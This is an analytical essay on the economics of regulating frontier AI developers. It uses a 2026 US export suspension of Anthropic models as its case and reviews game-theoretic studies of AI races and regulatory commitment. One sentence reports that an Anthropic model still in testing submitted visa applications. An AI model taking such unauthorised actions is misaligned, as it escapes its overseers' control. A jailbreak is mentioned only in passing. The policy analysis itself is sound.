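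Anthropic obeyed within hours anyway, and it had clear reasons to. It had filed for a share listing on 1 June, its last funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and a final court ruling can take months. In its separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic waited about six months for one. Suppose each period in the running example is a month and δ is 0.99. A developer that goes without permission for six months loses about 35. Even if it is certain to win in court, it does better to accept any demand that lets it resume business at once, as long as it would lose less than 35 by accepting. The pressure to accept is weaker when a court blocks the order while it considers the case. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge did so on 26 March, about a month after the government first acted.

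The order also affected companies that had received no letter. One person told Axios that it would ultimately stop companies from crossing the White House. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

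This looks a little like hold-up, because Anthropic had already finished and released the models, and it made promises about future ones to get them back. But the government didn't clearly extract anything that Anthropic would have refused in May. The company says its commitments partly continue nearly two years of joint work, and it had long favoured testing before release. The ratchet effect is at least as plausible a worry. Within three weeks, Anthropic had built a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and officials may now expect every developer to fix a jailbreak that fast.

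The case doesn't show that the government would suspend a developer it depended on. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running, so most customers had an alternative. The first users to regain Mythos 5 were US institutions that the government had chosen.

Using this kind of leverage may also weaken it. Nolan reports that after the shutdown, politicians in France and Britain argued that their countries should depend less on American AI. If they succeed, a future export order will hurt American developers more and protect foreign users less.

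### Did the threat make anyone safer?

Supporters of the order can point to the new filter and to the developer's promise to share more with the government. But we can't tell whether the threat improved safety, because we can't observe what Anthropic would have done if the government had made a polite request instead.

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the models less useful to defenders. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the improvement may have been small. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the shutdown prevented, or how many software flaws went unrepaired because defenders lacked the models for 18 days.

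The effect on other companies could matter more, and it is even harder to see. Developers who fear a shutdown may test more carefully, but they may also tell the government less, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned at the time. Either reaction would probably reduce the number of problems that officials hear about, so a year with few reported problems wouldn't show which had occurred.

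Later events don't settle the question either. In October, an Anthropic model still in testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident shows only that the June order didn't prevent every failure. Better evidence would come from comparing several developers before and after June 2026, for example on how long they take to fix a reported jailbreak. Even that comparison would be confounded because more capable models arrived in the same months.

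### Ways to restrain a regulator

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied a similar problem in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), which compares how five countries regulated telephone companies. A telephone network is expensive and can't be moved abroad, so an investor has to worry that the government will hold down prices once it is built. Levy and Spiller found that private companies invested steadily only in places that had three kinds of restraint together: limits on what the regulator could decide, obstacles to changing those limits, and institutions such as independent courts that enforced both.

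Jamaica wrote a guaranteed rate of return into its telephone company's licence, which left the regulator little to decide. Britain's regulator had more discretion, but it could change the telephone company's licence only with the company's consent or after referring the matter to a separate competition commission. Levy and Spiller argue that a country needs rigid rules if it has little else to restrain its officials, and can use flexible ones if it has more.

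By that standard, the United States has the courts, but in June it was short of the other two restraints. The export law gave the department wide discretion, and Lutnick changed the terms by letter twice in three weeks. A guaranteed licence like Jamaica's would be a bad answer, because the regulator may need to change the terms if new evidence shows that an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. New evidence rarely reveals that kind of danger in a telephone network.

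**Published criteria** would make hold-up easier to recognise, since developers could see whether a demand was new. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for them on 18 June. They asked what evidence the department had used, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government has since moved slowly towards publishing them. Officials kept their framework for testing new models secret after finishing it, but Michael said on 4 November that the White House's AI task force would publish a list of the laws that apply to AI developers within a week or two (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Michael also says the government can use export controls again if a developer fails to cooperate. The list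 would help, but developers still wouldn't know what counts as failing to cooperate. Publishing criteria also has a drawback, because a developer can aim to pass the test instead of making its model safe.

**Reasons and an appeal** would let a developer contest a mistake. Two American laws on excluding risky suppliers differ widely in procedure. According to Lawfare, one gives the company 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and court review. The other gives no notice, and it bars court review if the government limits disclosure of its decision. Thirty days' notice would have been useless in June, because it would have kept Fable 5 online until 12 July even if the jailbreak had been catastrophic. A hearing soon after the suspension would suit an emergency better.

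Appeals also fail when the government withdraws an order before a judge rules on it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts that Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the June order and dropped its case after access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is not neutral. But because no court ruled against the department, it can try the same legal theory again.

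**Limits in statute** bind officials more firmly than criteria they wrote themselves. The members of Congress pointed out that the export law already requires public notice and interagency consultation before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether it had complied. Such limits work when a court enforces them, as Judge Rita Lin did on 27 August when she struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim". She also wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). NPR, in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, expected the government to fight the ruling.

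**An independent agency** could keep decisions about permission separate from the government's other disputes. Michael is a senior official at the Pentagon, which still refuses to take Anthropic back as a supplier. As a vice chair of the task force, he also handles the government's relations with AI developers. Even if he is fair, Anthropic has reason to doubt it. An agency whose head the president couldn't dismiss at will would be more credible, and it could plan beyond the next election. But it might become too friendly with the few companies it regulates, or lack the intelligence it needs to judge when to act.

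**Compensation** makes the regulator pay for its demands. In the hold-up example, the extra safeguard cost the developer 5 a period and was worth 2 to the regulator, so the regulator would drop the demand if it had to cover that cost. The drawback is that compensation can also make the regulator slower to act in an emergency. Suppose a three-period suspension costs the public side 15 and avoids a harm of 50 if the danger is real. Ignoring discounting, the regulator should suspend when it puts the chance of real danger above 30 per cent. If it must also repay the developer's lost income of 18 whenever the danger is not real, it will wait until the chance is above about 49 per cent. That gap would be worrying if the harm were a catastrophe, though a larger harm would also lower both figures.

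### Limits or discretion

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the American government has imposed many duties on AI developers while leaving its own role vague. By its account, the executive can pull a model from the market without meeting a set threshold, publishing its reasons or facing an appeal. A president could use that power against a company whose model he considered "too woke" and call it a safety measure. Cato sees this as a threat to free speech, because people build and use AI to express themselves.

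Cato overstates the problem when it claims that a company has no way to challenge such action in court, since Anthropic challenged the Pentagon and won. But that case concerned a different order, and even the temporary block took about a month. If a government can shut down a product in an evening, it has most of the power it needs to punish a critic, regardless of what a judge later decides.

The case for discretion is that these dangers are new, and officials who can act only on last year's criteria can't respond to an ability that nobody foresaw. If Amazon had found a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos can do, even a week of hearings would have given attackers time to use it. The evidence may also come from a spy, whom publication could expose. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, allows that the June order may have reflected a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response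 (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*), and officials may not have known which it was on that Friday afternoon.

These arguments justify discretion for the first few days better than for the following months. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately on thin evidence, but end the suspension after 14 days unless they persuaded a judge, in secret if necessary, that the danger was real. In June that deadline would have fallen on the 26th, the day the Commerce Department first eased its controls. The limit might therefore have had little effect on the timing, but it would have changed the bargaining because Anthropic would have known it could wait two weeks.

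The same law could restrict what officials may ask for during a suspension. Under that limit, Commerce could have insisted on a fix for the jailbreak, but not on promises about models that Anthropic hadn't built. To get such promises, the government would have to write one rule that applies to every frontier developer, which Anthropic says it wants.

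## How does competition between developers change the game?

A single rule for every frontier developer would matter because developers watch each other as well as the regulator. The running example has so far had only one developer, but a developer with a rival can win customers by releasing first and may lose existing customers by waiting for a safeguard.

### The running example with a rival

Suppose that skipping the safeguard now brings 14 instead of 10, because the developer reaches the market before a rival that kept its own safeguard. The temptation rises from 4 to 8. If the regulator sees every breach and then withdraws permission permanently, keeping the safeguard is at least as good when

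6/(1 − δ) ≥ 14, that is, when δ ≥ 8/14, or about 0.57.

A rival can also make future permission less valuable. If the rival takes enough customers to cut the developer's income from 6 to 4 a period, while skipping still adds 8, the threshold for δ rises to 8/12, or about 0.67. Finally, a rival may drive the developer out of business. If there is a 25 per cent chance of that after each period, the developer needs a δ of at least 0.67/0.75, or about 0.89.

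The last column of the table uses the earlier sections' noisy signal, which can miss a breach or raise a false alarm. The payoffs are again illustrative.

| Situation | Lowest δ if the regulator sees every breach | Lowest δ with the noisy signal |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival** | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| **Temptation of 8** | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| **Temptation of 8, income of 4** | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| **The same, with a 25 per cent chance of ending** | 0.89 | none is high enough |

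Suspensions also have to be longer. With a δ of 0.9, an income of 6 and the noisy signal, a temptation of 8 requires a suspension of eight periods instead of three, so a compliant developer loses much more income to false alarms.

Competition does help the regulator in one way. If a careful rival can serve two-thirds of a suspended developer's users, the public loses 5 instead of 15 during a three-period suspension, so the regulator has less reason to relent. The suspended developer may also lose some of those users for good.

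A developer's position in the race can also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that falling behind leads players to develop unsafely. In its game, unsafe development earns a player more in every round, whatever the other player does, but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each on average, while two who are always unsafe each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore do better by being safe if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent.

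### One developer slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

If one rule set the pace for every company, an extra month of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing company would delay a month only for a cut of at least 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because the company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

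In the main scenario, the racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 57 per cent, so the reduction is only 27 per cent of that achieved by the common rule.

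These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. He took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. When he starts from a 25 per cent chance instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The model also suggests that safeguards can make a race faster. If every company has to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing companies increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to about 54 per cent, but the same safety effort would cut it to 4 per cent under a common limit on speed. Gan concludes that the White House accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

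In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about companies restraining themselves. In their model, two companies can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when that risk is low, but when it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium and both can settle at the speed of safety research.

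At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, and a company cannot bring about the better one just by slowing down. In one example, the rival will race whatever the leader does, and the leader can either race at once or slow down until the rival catches up. The leader would earn 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing first, so it races, even though the difference is small.

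### Punishing only broken pledges

A regulator could punish every developer that takes risks or only those that promised not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in a model of races between two developers. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The winner gets a large prize, but a developer that took risks may lose everything. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies earn more.

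If two developers both agree before the race to act safely, one that then breaks the agreement is slowed down as punishment. The punishment comes either from an outside institution or from the other developer, which also slows itself down by imposing it. Developers that refuse to commit can take risks without punishment, but this gives them no advantage over developers willing to commit, who also take risks when they have no partner.

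The results depend on the chance that risk-taking ends in disaster:

- Below about 33 per cent, two risk-takers do better than two safe developers, because the extra speed makes up for the danger.
- Between about 33 and 78 per cent, two safe developers would do better, but imitation leads most developers to take risks.
- Above about 78 per cent, developers end up being safe without any punishment.

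A voluntary scheme that punishes only broken pledges works better than punishing all risk-taking in two situations. If the danger is low and punishment slows the punished developer a lot but the punisher only a little, general punishment suppresses risk-taking that would have been beneficial, while the voluntary scheme spares developers who never pledged to avoid risks. If the danger is moderate but punishing a rival slows the punisher just as much, general punishment leaves a lot of unsafe development, and the voluntary scheme reduces it. The voluntary scheme is therefore most attractive to a regulator that can't tell how dangerous the technology is.

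However, the 33 per cent limit counts only the developers' own losses. If a disaster would also make outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, risk-taking benefits society only when the chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. If outsiders would lose ten times the prize, the limit is about 3 per cent. A regulator shouldn't let developers opt out of a safeguard against catastrophe just because they are honest about doing so.

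### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes two companies that depend on each other instead of competing. One builds a general-purpose model and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

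In a simple case of the model, revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two companies split it evenly. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the second company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The model builder can stop investing in safety, because the second company will have to meet the minimum alone. Safety falls to 0.49, the builder's profit rises to 0.245 and the second company's drops to about 0.005. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen one can lower safety by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the builder then earns more by continuing to invest.

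A stronger rule on both companies does much better. If the builder has to reach 0.5 and the second company has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. They couldn't achieve this by agreement alone, because once the builder had reached 0.5, the second company would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The rule works as a commitment device because each company can invest knowing that the other must too.

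Laufer and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about costs, some weak rule on the second company backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue. But the builder in their model invests in safety because customers pay for it. If customers won't pay for a safeguard against catastrophe, the builder has little safety investment to cut, and a common rule would cost both companies money. The result is most relevant to a regulator that sets rules for the thousands of companies building on frontier models but not for the developers of those models.

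### Who moves first, and what users notice

The regulation games by Yaghini and colleagues include no rival developer. Fairness and privacy regulators fine a model builder, and in each round one side moves first and the other responds. If the regulators move first, they announce the largest violation they will tolerate, and the builder then weighs its model's accuracy against the fines.

In a simulation of software that classifies people's gender from photographs, regulators who moved first could enforce a privacy limit ε that was on average 4.0 lower than when the developer moved first. The limit restricts how much one person's data can change what the model reveals, and lowering it by 4.0 makes it about 55 times stricter. As in the inspection game, a regulator gains by committing before the developer acts. But a developer with a competitor might lose customers if its model is slightly less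 accurate, so it might accept fines that a lone developer would avoid.

Competition could also reward safety if users can recognise it. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) describes a village with two genies that represent competing AI systems. One does whatever will make people feel their wish was granted. The other checks each possible action for the harm it would do, and sometimes refuses or suggests a different wish. Villagers choose a genie, talk about what happened and may switch.

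The game has a tipping point. If enough users choose the audited AI system, it will very probably displace its competitor, but below that level users tend to drift back to the competitor. There must also be few enough independent sources of information among users for them to learn from one another before their shared resources run out.

The audited genie doesn't always make the village better off. Its audit may measure the wrong harms or miss harm that comes late, and the model has no way to reverse adoption once everyone has adopted the genie. Lewis-Sandy's audit is also a self-audit, and the regulator plays little part in the model. A company could advertise its own audit in the same way, so a regulator would still have to check what the audit measures.

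### Language models playing companies and governments

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play a user who chose whether to trust an AI system, a developer who chose whether to comply with safety rules and a regulator who chose whether to enforce them. If the user trusted the system, the developer earned 3.5 for complying, 4 for breaking the rules under a lenient regulator and 2.5 for breaking them under a strict one. Enforcing the rules reduced the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5, but the regulator got a bonus for catching a developer that broke them.

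The researchers ran single-round and ten-round games, with either GPT-4o or Mistral Large playing all three roles. Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o developers and regulators cooperated often at first, then less and less, while the users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped at first but recovered after a few rounds, and the players tended towards trust, compliance and enforcement.

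In single rounds, the GPT-4o players became more trusting and compliant when users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. But with Mistral Large, users mostly stopped trusting, developers broke the rules and regulators didn't enforce them.

This is weak evidence about companies or governments. If replacing one language model with another can reverse a result, the result probably reflects the models more than the incentives. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the players were partly repeating descriptions of real regulators and developers from their training data. The models also had no shareholders, elections or licences to worry about. The experiment has only one developer, so it can't show the effects of competition, and both models are now old.

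Newer models may not be better substitutes for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models follow more extreme strategies than people do in an AI race game. Experiments with language models may be more useful for predicting how AI agents would behave if a company or agency let them negotiate than for predicting how people would behave.

### Which results survive when breaches are hard to see

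The models make very different assumptions about what anyone can observe.

| Study | Who sees what | What remains if breaches are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | companies simply obey the common rule | the race, but not the full benefit of the rule |
| Fudenberg and Koh | each company sees its rival's progress, at once or after a delay | racing at low risk and restraint at high risk |
| Han and colleagues | the punisher sees every broken pledge | freedom for honest risk-takers, with more cheating on pledges |
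| Laufer and colleagues | the regulator can enforce a minimum level of safety | neither the harm from a weak rule nor the benefit of a strong one |
| Yaghini and colleagues | regulators estimate the size of a violation | perhaps the advantage of moving first, if the estimates are good enough |
| Lewis-Sandy | users recognise harm afterwards and talk about it | little, if the harm comes late or all at once |
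| Buscemi and colleagues | players can react to what the others did in earlier rounds | unknown, since the experiment didn't test it |

The pessimistic results hold up best when compliance cannot be fully verified. Suspicion of rivals is enough to make companies race, even if they cannot see what those rivals are doing. Most of the cooperative results depend on someone noticing a breach and responding to it.

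Han and colleagues assume that every cheat is caught, but they also tested a weaker punishment. When an outside institution slowed cheats by half as much, the voluntary scheme became less effective in the middle range of danger. Catching only half of the cheats would probably have a similar effect, because it also halves the expected punishment.

Fudenberg and Koh represent hidden progress as a delay before a company sees its rival's models. If the risk of disaster is high enough, restraint can last regardless of the delay, because racing would endanger the company's own profits. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short. With the numbers from their earlier example, but a constant risk whenever models are ahead of safety, mutual restraint is worth 0.40. Racing is worth 0.34 if the rival responds at once, but the value of racing rises towards 0.42 as the delay grows.

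The delay in detection matters because a company that races in secret can build a lead that its rival never closes. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay if they are allowed to tell others how far a company's unreleased models have advanced. The access agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2026 mainly covered safety, so they may do little to reassure a competitor about how fast the other company is advancing.

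### Rivals outside the regulator's reach

A national regulator can't inspect or license every company that competes with its developers. Developers therefore argue that conditions should bind them only if their rivals accept the same ones, and some have written similar clauses into their policies.

This argument holds for some developers in the running example. Suppose the temptation is 4 when the rival is bound by the same condition and 8 when it isn't. If the regulator sees every breach, a developer with a δ between 0.4 and 0.57 keeps its promise only when the rival is bound. Developers with a higher δ keep it either way, and those with a lower δ break it either way. With the noisy signal, the choice depends on the rival's acceptance for developers with a δ between 0.67 and 0.83.

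A foreign rival also makes it harder to punish a developer at home. Suppose the regulator gets 5 each period if everyone uses a model with the safeguard and −5 if everyone uses one without it. If all the users of a suspended model switch to a foreign one without safeguards, the regulator loses 30 over a three-period suspension, compared with 15 without a foreign rival, so it has more reason to relent.

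But on the same numbers, a regulator shouldn't simply wait for foreign rivals. If it imposes the condition and 30 per cent of users leave for the foreign model, its payoff is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2. Without the condition, the domestic developer skips the safeguard too and the payoff is −5. The condition is worth having unless nearly everyone leaves. One company's restraint also helps in Gan's model, where it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. However, Gan leaves out foreign rivals and finds that with a smaller prize, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

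Waiting for every rival to accept a condition also lets the least careful company decide the rules for all the others. A developer that wants to avoid the condition can always say that its foreign rivals haven't really accepted it. Some safeguards also help a developer compete. If it protects its model weights well, for example, a rival can't catch up by stealing them.

Governments face the same difficulty with each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes two governments that would both rather pause than race. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Monitoring helps only if it reveals a secret advance while the other government can still respond. A promise to stop if the other side stops is therefore not enough when a country might finish before anyone notices.

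Developers could make their promises depend on one another without government involvement, but antitrust law may be an obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a scheme in which developers share an outside auditor and pause certain work if any one of their models fails its tests. A court might see this as competitors agreeing to restrict output. A legally required pause would not violate antitrust law.

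A regulator could immediately require secure weights, misuse monitoring and incident reports, including from foreign companies that want to sell in its market. Outside rivals could more easily undermine a limit on how fast developers build stronger models, so that limit could take effect only once the regulator finds that the main competitors have accepted it and that inspectors can check their compliance.
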